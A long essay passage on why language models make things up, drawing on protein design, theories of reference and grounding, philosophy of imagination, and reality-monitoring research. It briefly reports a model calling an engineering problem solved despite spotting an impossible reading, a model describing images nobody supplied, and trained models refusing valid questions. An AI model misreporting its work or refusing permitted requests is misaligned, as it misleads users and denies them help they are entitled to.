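Suppose there are four possible distances and the background gives each a probability of 25 per cent. A prediction of 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent scores 0.01 bits, while one of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent scores 1.76 bits. The search is for sequences with a high average score over all pairs.

A high score means only that the network is confident, so the researchers made 129 of the proteins in bacteria. *Accurate and efficient protein sequence design* notes that their sequences were new and unrelated to those of the proteins used to train the network. A review, *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, reports that 62 of them dissolved and showed the expected type of structure. The original abstract counts only the 27 that formed uniform particles and whose measurements matched the predicted structure.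 The success rate was therefore 48 or 21 per cent, depending on the standard. The researchers also determined the detailed structures of three of the proteins, and all three closely matched the designs.

Later, more ambitious designs included proteins made of several identical chains, some of them rings 10 nanometres across (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022, *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*). The crystal structures of seven designs differed from the computer models by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than half the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms. All seven differed considerably from previously known structures. The same group also put chosen active sites into invented proteins (*Scaffolding protein functional sites using deep learning*) and designed light-producing enzymes (*De novo design of luciferases using deep learning*).

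The search rewards any sequence that makes the network confident, including one that exploits the network's errors. *De novo design of high-affinity binders of bioactive helical peptides* warns that the method can produce such "adversarial" sequences. Success rates measured only by computer therefore call for some caution. In *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, 74 per cent of roughly 28,000 designs had scores that predicted folding. This shows that the search was efficient, but the researchers still needed laboratory tests to find out which designs folded.

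A new protein design has no natural counterpart, but the prediction that it will fold into a given shape is still a claim about the world and can be false. A neural network can make useful predictions about such designs because it learned from real proteins, much as a language model learns from text about real cities.

### Truth in a story

A short story doesn't claim that its events happened, so they can't be false in the way a wrong founding date is, and a reliability score doesn't apply to them. But if someone presents the same sentences as a memoir, they become claims about a life. In Renze's audit, almost none of them had any support.

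People can still be right or wrong about what happens in a story. The philosopher David Lewis explained how in *Truth in Fiction* (1978). A statement is true in a story if it holds in the possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and which are otherwise as similar as possible to ours. Lewis took his examples from Sherlock Holmes:

| Statement | In the stories | Reason |
|---|---|---|
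| Holmes lives in Baker Street | True | The text gives his address |
| Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo | True | The text gives the street, and a map of London gives the distances |
| Holmes lives in Paris | False | It contradicts the text |
| Inspector Lestrade has blood type A | Neither | The closest worlds disagree |

The second statement appears nowhere in the stories, but readers assume that London's streets are where they really are unless the stories place them elsewhere. A chatbot that only searched the text would wrongly call the statement unsupported.

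In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake killed its victim by climbing down a bell rope and back up. Lewis cites an argument that this kind of snake can't climb ropes. If we fill the gaps in the story with facts about our world, Holmes got the case wrong. Lewis therefore offers a second way to fill them, using what people generally believed where and when the author wrote, and then Holmes is right. The verdict depends on which standard we choose, just as it depends on the choice of reference world in Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination.

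Similarly, we judge a supposition such as "If Champlain had built at Quebec a year later, his book would say 1609" by whether the second part follows from the first, given what we know about how books record events. The sentence doesn't assert that he built a year later.

### What rejects the bad output?

In each case, something limits which outputs can pass. The kernel rejects invalid steps, tests reject some faulty programs, laboratory measurements reject chains that don't fold, and the text of a story rules out some statements about it. A strict enough filter can make a very unreliable generator useful. If a share *g* of its attempts is good, and a checker accepts every good attempt and a share *b* of the bad ones, the share of accepted attempts that are good is

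$$\frac{g}{g+(1-g)\,b}$$

Suppose that only 1 per cent of attempts are good:

| Bad attempts the checker accepts | Accepted attempts that are good |
|---|---|
| All (no checking) | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

This is why an AI system can produce a reliable proof after thousands of failed attempts. The formula assumes that the generator isn't searching for outputs that exploit the checker's mistakes. If it is, as in the protein search, more bad attempts will pass than a test on ordinary errors suggests.

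A referent is one such constraint. The hamlet's history allows only one correct founding date, but we need a record of that history to identify it. Without the parish page, we could check only that the date has four digits and falls in a plausible century, and most wrong dates would pass. By contrast, someone who knows the rules can check a proof without any outside record.

One could object that the rules are themselves an external standard. *Epistemic Value of Proof* supports this by arguing that formal correctness tracks mathematical correctness because logicians designed formal systems to capture how mathematicians already reasoned. The kernel also runs outside the model, and a tool result counts as a source in the sense used here. On that reading, the Fermat and Riemann proofs had a source, and the agent that approved a false lemma shows what can happen when a model relies on its own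 judgement instead.

Checking a proof differs from looking up a date, even though the objection is right about the checker's role. Lean's kernel has no record of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Its rules can check proofs of theorems nobody has thought of yet, whereas a parish register can check only events someone wrote down in it. Mathematics therefore refutes the claim that reliable output needs an observed object or a record of the answer, but not the weaker claim that it needs a check that persuasive wording alone can't satisfy.

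## Do a model's words refer to anything?

Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whatever its symbols stand for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols that a machine handles this way could stand for anything, except in the minds of their readers. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's words refer to anything, but neither answer explains much about how often the model makes things up.

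### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad was writing about programs that combine symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. A programmer can read the symbols as statements about horses or diseases, but the program would run the same way if nobody did.

Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters. A person who already speaks another language might eventually succeed, as codebreakers have with ancient scripts, because they know a lot about the world and about language. A person with no first language would go from one definition to another forever without learning what any word meant. Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was in this second position.

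Harnad's proposed solution was to ground words in perception. A system would keep copies of what its senses receive, which would let it tell one horse from another, and it would learn which features distinguish horses from everything else. "Horse" would then be its name for things with those features. A system that recognises horses and stripes could also learn "zebra" from a definition, without seeing one. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad calls the sensory route direct grounding and the verbal route indirect grounding.

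A language model differs from a symbolic program of this kind because it turns tokens into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. But a vector for "horse" learned from text may be no more connected to actual horses than a dictionary entry is. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

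The best-known argument that models can't learn meaning from text alone comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself, though it has never seen any of the things they are about. The argument runs roughly as follows:

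1. Meaning is a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something other than language.
2. The octopus receives only the signals.
3. Nobody can work out what signals mean from the signals alone.
4. The octopus therefore hasn't learned what the signals mean, however well it predicts them.
5. A model trained only on text is in the same position, so it hasn't learned what its words mean either.

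Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would be exposed if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. It knew nothing about coconuts, so it would fail to give an appropriate answer. This prediction about reliability now looks wrong, since chatbots answer such questions well.

Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. The philosophical question remains, because fluent answers alone don't show that the octopus means anything by them. But this version no longer predicts errors. If the octopus's answers are as good as a person's, it makes no extra mistakes that a lack of meaning could explain.

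### Meaning without a referent

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus argument assumes that meaning depends on a connection to objects, which is what it needs to prove. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine is possible. People can also reason about the king of San Francisco, for example by guessing which part of the city he would live in.

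Even words for ordinary objects don't seem to get their meaning from a set of examples. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. In each case, someone pays for the stamp so that a letter will be delivered. People know what the word means even though nobody has thought of every possible stamp. According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery.

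A model can learn many such relations from text because people who had the concepts wrote it. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, researchers showed GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes computers use for them. GPT-3 then gave good codes for other colour names, which suggests it had learned from text how the colours relate to one another.

But relations between concepts don't fully determine what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions from the word "water", yet they would have been talking about the different liquids on their own planets. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some words and treat it as one optional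 part of meaning. Their reply gives a reason to think a model's words can be meaningful, but leaves open whether "Paris" in its output refers to Paris.

### A chain of earlier speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) address this question in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Suppose that ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, a logic student, sends you a text message with the same words. The ants' trail has no meaning. Luke's message makes a false claim about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved that result. Luke has therefore referred to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano actually describes Gödel.

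The explanation comes from Putnam and Saul Kripke. In Kripke's simplified picture, someone gives a thing a name, other people learn the name from them, and later uses refer to that thing because they belong to this chain. A speaker doesn't need to have encountered the thing or know anything accurate about it. Putnam added that people rely on experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false when they point to an elm and call it a beech.

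Training text is part of these chains. When a model outputs "Champlain founded Quebec in 1611", it uses a name whose history leads back to the city. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that words in a training set have such histories whether or not the model can detect them, whereas the octopus argument treats text as bare form. This doesn't fully answer Bender and Koller, who were mainly asking whether a model can learn the connection between words and things, because a word could have that connection without the model having learned it.

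For its words to refer, a model may have to belong to a community of speakers, and perhaps also intend to use words as that community does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can meet these conditions, and they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. But they warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the objection about intention further. It accepts that a word's history helps determine its reference, but argues that the speaker's intention may matter too. Luke can intend to refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Luke's case therefore shows that reference doesn't require knowledge, but leaves open whether it requires intention.

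A model's words might refer to things even if the model has no intentions, if it is more like a library than a speaker. A printed book can refer to Shakespeare even though the printing press has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), argue that generated text can inherit reference in a similar way, through a causal chain from the original writing. What they call the novel reference problem is a difficulty for this view. If a model makes up a new name for something, the name has no earlier uses from which to inherit its reference.

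### What would connect a model's internal states to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière focus on the model's internal states. They argue that an internal state represents something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because this information was useful. The second condition allows for mistakes. A heart that fails to pump blood is malfunctioning because hearts exist to pump blood. Similarly, a state that exists because it carried useful information about something can misrepresent that thing.

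Text can supply the information. Most people have learned about enriched uranium only from others, yet they can still think about it. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training that rewards accurate answers, because the facts about the world then partly determine which internal states remain after training. They add that a model that occasionally hallucinates can still meet both conditions.

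More tentatively, they argue that predicting text may be enough for a model's words to refer in narrow domains. Othello-GPT learned only to predict moves in written records of Othello games but developed internal states that recorded whose piece was on each square. When researchers changed one of these states, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests, without a full defence, that the right patterns of word use, caused in the right way, could be enough for language in general.

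Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, though adding them seems an obvious solution, especially if Harnad was right about perception. A model could learn patterns among pixels without any of its states having the function of representing what is in the picture. They consider CLIP, a program that matches images with text, a poor candidate for semantic grounding, and they think a text-only chatbot rewarded for accuracy is a better one. Harnad also held that a stored sensory image, like the image in a camera, means nothing by itself.

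A robot body doesn't help ground a language model's words if the model never learns from what the robot does. The case is different when training rewards successful action, as it does for newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss in a 2026 blog post. Images can also teach a model about shapes and colours that people seldom describe in words, but models that accept images still misread them.

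Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with this account that the connection between representations and things matters most, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. A reader of the blog post objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. If those states count as representing the world, the conditions may be too easy to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this result, since they don't claim that a system with meaningful states understands anything. But many people who ask whether a chatbot's words mean something want to know whether the chatbot understands anything.

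According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Reference and truth can come apart

The next table assumes that a model's words can refer. In the second row, the court case is invented.

| Output | Does its subject refer? | Does a source support it? | Is it true? |
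|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of Italy." | Yes, to Paris | No | No |
| "*Alder v. Northmoor Ferries* was a victory for the passengers." | No | No | No |
| "Paris is the capital of France", with an encyclopedia page in the context | Yes, to Paris | Yes | Yes |
| "The king of San Francisco does not exist." | No | Yes | Yes |

Sentences can be true or false with or without a referent. If models' words can't refer to anything, every answer in the second column becomes "no", but the other two columns stay the same as long as we judge the sentences as readers understand them, as every study of error rates does. A lawyer can check the sentence about France against the encyclopedia without deciding whether the octopus argument is sound.

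The name of the invented case is what philosophers call an empty name. Bertrand Russell would have counted the sentence about the case as false, while P. F. Strawson would have called it neither true nor false. Their disagreement makes little difference in court, because citing a case implies that it exists, and that claim is false on either view.

Conceptual role theory helps to explain why invented court cases are convincing. The sentence about such a case describes two parties, a dispute and a result, related in the way a lawyer would expect, so a reader cannot tell from the wording that the case does not exist.

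The invented name could also match a real case by coincidence. On the causal theory, it still wouldn't refer to that case, just as the ants' trail doesn't refer to Peano. But a clerk who looked up the name would find a real decision, which might even support the sentence.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models avoid the symbol grounding problem by using text to which people have already given meaning, and that they can only subtract from that meaning, through hallucinations. This describes the invented case fairly well. A sentence that gives the wrong founding date for Quebec is different, because it is false but still refers to Quebec.

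### What semantic grounding could explain about errors

Semantic grounding can't explain why one model's error rate changes so much from one situation to another. In HalluHard, for example, a search tool more than halved Claude Opus 4.5's share of hallucinated claims. The model's parameters were the same with and without the tool, so whatever connected its internal states to the world was the same too. Even if a model with a search engine counts as a different system with a better connection to the world, the improvement comes from the pages it finds, which is evidential grounding.

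Being able to refer to something also doesn't supply arbitrary facts about it. Someone who has lived in a hamlet all their life can recognise every house in it, and the hamlet's name certainly refers when they use it. But they may not know when the hamlet was founded, and if they guess, they will probably be wrong.

A thought experiment by Coelho Mollo and Millière completely separates whether a model's states represent anything from how often the model errs. Suppose an untrained model's random parameters, by an extraordinary coincidence, exactly match those of a trained one. On their theory, the untrained model's states represent nothing, because they have no history of training. Yet the two models would be equally likely to give any particular answer, so their error rates would be identical.

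In real models, semantic grounding and accuracy may be correlated even if grounding doesn't cause accuracy, because the same training can produce both. Rewarding true answers makes a model more accurate and, if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, also gives its states something to represent.

Internal states that track the world could directly reduce one kind of error. Othello-GPT's record of the board helps it predict legal moves in games it has never seen, where a model that had only memorised sequences would often fail. The same should apply to other subjects with a regular structure, such as colours or directions. Researchers can test this by altering these states and counting the mistakes that follow, as they did with the board. Such a test measures how accurately the states track their subject. A state that represents the board wrongly is still about the board, but the moves based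 on it will be wrong.

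## How well do older theories of imagination describe model output?

People also produce detailed content about things they aren't perceiving, as when they picture an absent friend, plan a journey or dream. Philosophers have disagreed since ancient Greece about how far to trust such content. We can test how well their theories describe closed-book answers, which a model generates without a source in its input.

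### Aristotle on appearances that outlast perception

Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, separates imagination from the senses because visions appear to us even with our eyes shut, and because sensations are always true while imaginations are "for the most part false". Yet he concludes that imagination is a movement that results from actually perceiving something. Its traces stay in the sense organs and resemble the original sensations, so they guide the behaviour of animals, and of people during illness or sleep.

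The idea of lasting traces fits a language model quite well. Training changes the parameters, and those changes remain when the training text is no longer available. The output resembles the text that caused the changes, much as Aristotle's images resemble sensations.

Aristotle's description of imaginings as "for the most part false" fits model output less well. Claude Fable 5.2 answered most of the difficult specialist questions it was given correctly from memory, whereas records confirmed very few of the anecdotes in the memoir that ChatGPT drafted for Renze. Both systems generated text from their parameters, but the main difference was that the specialist facts had been published and most of Renze's private life had not. A single verdict on unsupported output therefore can't cover both cases. Nor does the description fit everything in Aristotle's own account, since the appearance left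 by seeing a colour can be accurate. Some scholars also think that *phantasia*, usually translated as "imagination", means something closer to a perception-like appearance.

Aristotle also noticed that a false appearance can exist alongside a true judgement. The sun appears to be a foot across, even though we believe it is bigger than the inhabited world. GPT-4 did something similar when it wrote that 13 is a factor of 9677 but rejected the same claim in a new session. The comparison is loose, because a person has the appearance and the judgement at the same time and can use the judgement to decide what to say. GPT-4 produced the correction only when someone asked a separate question.

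The larger difference is where the traces come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Aristotle's Psychology*, Aristotle thought that some lower animals perceive but don't imagine. A text-only model would instead have something like imagination but no senses. It learns from people's reports of what they perceived, and it can reproduce a report faithfully and still be wrong, as with Champlain's southern passage into the lake on Cape Breton. But reports also cover far more than any one person could see, so a model can be right about many things it never perceived.

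### Hume on copies and missing shades

In "Of the Origin of our Ideas", the opening section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume divides the contents of the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations, passions and emotions as we first experience them. Ideas are the fainter images of these that we use in thinking. Hume held that every simple idea, such as that of a particular red, first comes from an impression that it resembles. Complex ideas combine simple ones, so they needn't match anything we have experienced. Hume could imagine a New Jerusalem with golden pavements and ruby walls, though he had never seen such a city.

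Many invented references combine parts of real ones, much as Hume's imagined New Jerusalem combines familiar materials into a city he had never seen. In the biomedical test, one response combined the title of a real study of fat tissue with the identifying number of a real orthodontics paper. Hume's account helps explain why such references look familiar, but not how often a combination is true. A model that correctly dates the founding of Quebec to 1608 is also combining parts.

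Hume's main evidence was that impressions always come first. We teach a child the idea of scarlet by showing them something scarlet, people born blind have no ideas of colour, and nobody can form an accurate idea of the taste of pineapple without tasting one. By this standard, a text-only model has no idea of pineapple's taste. It can still say correctly that people find pineapple sweet and acidic, because people who had tasted it wrote that down. Hume's test concerns whether someone has an idea, so it is closer to symbol grounding than to how often their statements are true.

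Hume allowed one exception to his general rule. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one, and we arrange the others in front of him from darkest to lightest. He will notice a gap where the missing shade should be, and Hume thought he could form the idea of that shade from his imagination. Hume thought the case was too unusual to justify changing the rule.

Language models routinely fill gaps of this kind, and this helps to explain which of their unsupported claims are likely to be right. If the shades have lightness values of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 60, the missing value is 40. A model can compare two numbers it has never seen together for the same reason, because the answer follows from a pattern. But if four villages along a road date from 1790, 1852, 1811 and 1874, those dates don't determine when a fifth village between the second and the third was founded. Under Kalai and Vempala's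 distinction, the missing shade is a systematic fact and the fifth village's founding date is an arbitrary one.

### Is fluency the same as vivacity?

Hume held that ideas differ from impressions only in "force and vivacity". A chatbot's false answer can read as smoothly as a true one, so fluency might seem to be the counterpart of vivacity, which would suggest that models mistake ideas for impressions.

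Vivacity is a quality of an experience that is supposed to help the person having it tell seeing from thinking, whereas readers judge fluency in the finished text. A fluent sentence may come from a supplied document, a fact in the model's parameters or a guess, and readers cannot tell which from its fluency. The model's internal confidence is closer to vivacity because it varies from answer to answer and is often somewhat related to accuracy. But it can be high for the wrong reason, as when a model has learned a widely repeated misprint.

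Vivacity is an imperfect guide for telling imagination from perception, even in people. Hume accepted that ideas can approach impressions in sleep, fever or madness. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought Hume's proposal nonsensical, because it makes sensation, memory, belief and imagination of the same object differ only in degree. *Imagery*, a 2026 review, says vividness can't be the only criterion, because people can vividly imagine impossible objects and can sometimes move an image around at will, which they can't do with a real scene. The review therefore uses "strength" for a combination of properties that includes vividness, plausibility and controllability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011), revised in January 2026, reports no consensus on any feature that clearly separates mental imagery from perception.

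### Sartre on why an image can't be inspected

In *The Imaginary* (1940), Jean-Paul Sartre argued that someone who imagines a chair is aware of the chair, not of a faint inner picture of it, though in a different way from someone who sees it.

Hopkins, in *Sartre*, uses Sartre's example of a cube to explain how imagining differs from perceiving. When we look at what we take to be a cube, some of its faces are hidden. It could be a hollow front, but we can walk round it to check. We also imagine a cube from some angle, but then there is nothing to check. It is a cube because we set out to imagine one, and if we turn it round in our minds and find only three sides, we have started imagining something else. Sartre called this quasi-observation. In an extract reprinted in New Learning Online's *Sartre on the Imaginary*, he writes that the imagined object "includes in itself nothing but what I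 am conscious of".

Suppose a chatbot has described an imaginary bookshop in Hong Kong, and the user asks what is on the top shelf. The model may answer "travel guides" and, when asked about the window, may describe one that suits a shop selling travel guides. The description becomes more detailed and may stay consistent, but the user hasn't observed anything. If the shop were real, the second question could reveal that the first answer was wrong, but the only facts about an invented shop are the model's earlier answers, so agreement with them isn't evidence that the shop exists.

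Sartre sometimes made the stronger claim that we learn nothing from our images. Hopkins replies that this is false as stated. A person can learn whether they are able to imagine a three-part fugue by trying to, and they may learn that a shirt and tie would clash by imagining them together. Hopkins therefore distinguishes the world imagined, meaning any real things the imagining is about, from the world as imagined. On this reading, Sartre's point is only that observation can't teach us anything about the world as imagined, because we have already settled what it contains.

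Even this narrower claim applies only to a person who makes the image and inspects it. A chatbot's user didn't make the output, so they can learn from it. Someone who doesn't know when Champlain founded Quebec can learn the date from a closed-book answer, although they may need a source to be sure of it. The information came from historians, through the training text. The Riemann proof is a stronger case, since mathematicians learned something from it that nobody had known.

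Sartre also thought that imagining never presents its object as real and present. People who picture a friend across the table don't normally expect the friend to speak. He recognised that dreams and hallucinations were a problem for this claim, and compared a dreamer to a reader so absorbed in a story that they have lost their sense of the real world. Model output often presents imagined objects as real. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed diseases from images that nobody had supplied, and worded the diagnoses as it would have for real images. A description of an imagined X-ray can have exactly the same wording as a report on a real one, and readers will take both as reports unless something marks the difference.

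### Kind and Williamson on imagining with constraints

The philosophers Amy Kind and Timothy Williamson think imagination can give us knowledge. Kind (2022), in *Learning to Imagine*, distinguishes two uses. Transcendent imagining takes us beyond the actual world, as in fiction or daydreams, while instructive imagining helps us learn about it. Someone who imagines a flying elephant inside an ordinary briefcase succeeds at transcendent imagining. But a shopper who wants to know whether a laptop will fit in that briefcase must not imagine the briefcase as bigger inside than outside.

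*Imagining Under Constraints* (Kind, 2016) argues that although we are free to imagine anything, we can still restrict what we imagine in light of the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kind's two restrictions. The reality constraint requires the imagined situation to match the world as it is, and the change constraint requires any change we imagine to develop according to its logical consequences.

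Suppose a sofa is 210 cm long, 95 cm high and 80 cm deep, and a doorway is 90 cm wide and 200 cm high. We imagine carrying the sofa through end first. Its depth fits the doorway's width and its height fits easily, so it will go through if there is room to line it up. If we misremember the depth as 100 cm, we break the reality constraint and wrongly conclude that the sofa won't fit in that position. If we have the right measurements but imagine the sofa shrinking as it moves, we break the change constraint.

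Williamson, in *Collective Imagining*, describes a similar procedure for judging statements of the form "If I do X, Y will happen":

1. Suppose that you do X.
2. Develop the supposition in imagination, using your background knowledge and your usual expectations about what follows from what.
3. Accept the whole statement if Y happens in the imagined situation, reject it if Y doesn't happen, and stay undecided if the situation settles nothing.

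Williamson calls this offline updating because it uses the same habits of expectation we use when we learn that something has really happened. Big Think's *Essential Imagination* quotes his summary that knowledge, "far from limiting imagination, enables it to serve its central function".

This describes a grounded model better than the older theories do. A document or search result can supply the starting facts, and a calculator, proof checker or good reasoning can control what follows from them. The two constraints can fail separately. On HalluWorld's game maps, GPT-5.5 met the reality constraint almost perfectly, rarely misreading what was directly visible, but it often broke the change constraint when it had to work out the effects of actions. In a closed-book answer about a hamlet, by contrast, the model may reason perfectly well, but it never had the starting fact.

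### Does the imagination do any of the work?

Kinberg and Levy, in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*, doubt that imagination is reliable enough for this role. A clear mental picture of a familiar kind of task doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In one experiment Kinberg and Levy cite, many people expected a ball shot from a curved tube to keep curving, but it travels in a straight line. In another, people watched two objects collide and judged which was heavier. They were right as much as 95 per cent of the time in some versions where both objects were moving, but less than 30 per cent in some where one was stationary.

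They also question one of Kind's best examples, the inventor Nikola Tesla, who wrote in his autobiography that he built and tested machines in his mind and that they invariably worked as he expected. In the same book, Tesla admitted that his early ideas were almost always delusive because he knew so little about the relevant principles. After his death, a report on his papers concluded that most of the work from his last 15 years was speculative and contained no sound new methods.

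Kinberg and Levy's main objection is a dilemma about why we should trust an imagined result. If we trust it because we deliberately applied sound principles, they argue, then we made an ordinary inference that happened to take place in the imagination, and imagination deserves no more credit than pencil and paper would if we had written the inference down. The other possible reason is that imagination has a good record on similar questions, but they find that record mixed.

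The dilemma matters less for language models, because users seldom care whether a correct answer counts as a special form of knowledge, but both halves of it are still useful. If a model shows its working, someone can check the principles it used. If it doesn't, the only reason to trust the answer is the model's measured accuracy on similar questions. Researchers can measure this, but accuracy on one task is weak evidence of accuracy on another, as the collision experiment also shows for people.

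Williamson also argues that imagination uses scarce mental resources, so it probably evolved because it was useful, for example by letting us compare possible actions without trying them all. Kinberg and Levy reply that evolution selects whatever improves survival and reproduction, which isn't always accuracy. If missing a predator is fatal, natural selection can favour animals that raise many false alarms. Training can have a similar effect on a model, because scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" favours guessing.

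### How people tell imagination from reality

A person who imagines a tiger also needs to be able to tell that no tiger is there. Psychologists call this ability reality monitoring. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* distinguishes reality testing, which separates real from imagined things during perception, from reality monitoring in the strict sense, which separates them in memory.

In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out the standard account of how people distinguish memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. People use these differences to judge where a memory came from, and they make mistakes when an imagined event was unusually detailed or took little effort to imagine.

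In a famous 1910 experiment on the perceptual version, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. None of them noticed the projections, and they mistook the pictures for their own imagination. The experiment is difficult to repeat because people who suspect that a real picture might appear start to look for it.

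Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, solved this by testing each person only once. Participants looked at flickering visual noise and imagined a pattern of stripes tilted left or right. They did this ten times, rating how vivid the image was each time. On the tenth, a real striped pattern gradually appeared in the noise until it was barely detectable. Its stripes were either tilted the same way as the imagined ones or perpendicular to them. Participants then reported whether a real pattern had been there.

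Of the 272 people in the final sample, 41 per cent judged the pattern real when it matched what they were imagining, compared with 25 per cent when it didn't. In the matching group, those who judged it real also gave their own imagery a higher average vividness rating, 3.12 out of 5 against 2.16. If people simply discounted whatever they were trying to imagine, the matching pattern should have been harder to recognise as real. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain adds the two signals together and judges the total against a threshold:

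$$P=V+\alpha X,\qquad \text{judged real if } P>T$$

Here *V* is the strength of the imagery, *X* is the strength of the signal from the eyes, α is the weight given to that signal and *T* is the reality threshold. The model keeps a separate total for each tilt. Suppose that *T* is 2.5 and α is 1, and that someone is imagining stripes tilted left:

| What is on the screen | Imagery | Total for left tilt | Total for right tilt | Judgement |
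|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left tilt, strength 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | Real |
| Right tilt, strength 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Imagined |
| Only noise | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | Imagined |
| Only noise | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 | Real |

The last row would be a hallucination in the ordinary sense, and a second experiment tested that case. It never showed a real pattern, but 40 of the 339 participants reported one, and they rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did. The experiments ran online, and the first excluded 128 of its 400 recruits, mostly because they saw the stripes poorly in a separate test. The results concern simple patterns near the limit of visibility, so they are limited evidence about richer kinds of hallucination.

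### What would a model's reality monitor have to do?

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why the brain has to tell imagination from perception. To imagine whether a couch will fit through a door, the brain needs what it has learned about how objects move. Keeping a second copy of all that knowledge just for imagining would be wasteful. Copying only the current scene wouldn't help, just as a photograph of a video game can't show what happens next. The brain therefore reuses its perceptual system for imagining, and then has to work out which of that system's activity came from the outside world.

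A language model also uses one system, the same set of parameters, to summarize a supplied document and to describe a bookshop that doesn't exist. But directly copying human reality monitoring wouldn't solve the model's problem. Reality monitoring distinguishes signals that came from outside from those that came from inside, and in a closed-book answer, a correct "1608" and an incorrect "1611" both come from inside the model.

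The clues people use to tell imagination from reality also work poorly. Dijkstra and colleagues consider two of them, sensory richness and a sense of deliberate control, and conclude that neither works in every case. Richness is even less useful for generated text, because a model can add a street name or a date as easily as leave it out. Many of the anecdotes in Renze's memoir included real employers and places, but no record mentioned the scenes.

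Some researchers have compared reality monitoring with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates images and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* proposes that the brain has a mechanism with a similar role. *Beyond the reducing valve* applies Dijkstra and Fleming's threshold to machine-generated pictures and hypothesizes that people will accept them as real sooner if the system includes a generator that has learned what natural images look like. If that is right, a discriminator isn't enough to catch false references, because it learns whether something looks like the real examples, and a well-made false reference looks exactly like a real one.

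A useful counterpart would have to do four things:

- It would record what the model has actually received. This is easier for a computer than for a brain, because ordinary software can check whether an image is attached.
- It would judge each claim separately, checking whether the context supports it and, if not, how well the model learned it in training. Internal signals of unfamiliarity do part of this job, but they miss false statements that the training data often repeats.
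- It would control the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out an impossible gauge reading in an engineering problem but still reported the problem as solved.
- It would need a suitable threshold. The models that Ahmed and colleagues trained to decline questions about missing images also refused some questions about valid ones.

Even then, it would measure whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true. People have the same limitation. Someone whose reality monitoring works can correctly remember reading that a hamlet dates from 1825 and still be wrong about the date if the page had a misprint.

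### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit?

The usual name for these errors, "hallucination", comes from the study of perception, but some researchers prefer "confabulation", from the study of memory, or "bullshit", from the study of dishonesty. In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus. Confabulation is false recall without intent to deceive, as when a patient with memory loss describes a visit that never took place and believes the story. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit*, used "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for whether it is true, which differs from lying because a liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it.

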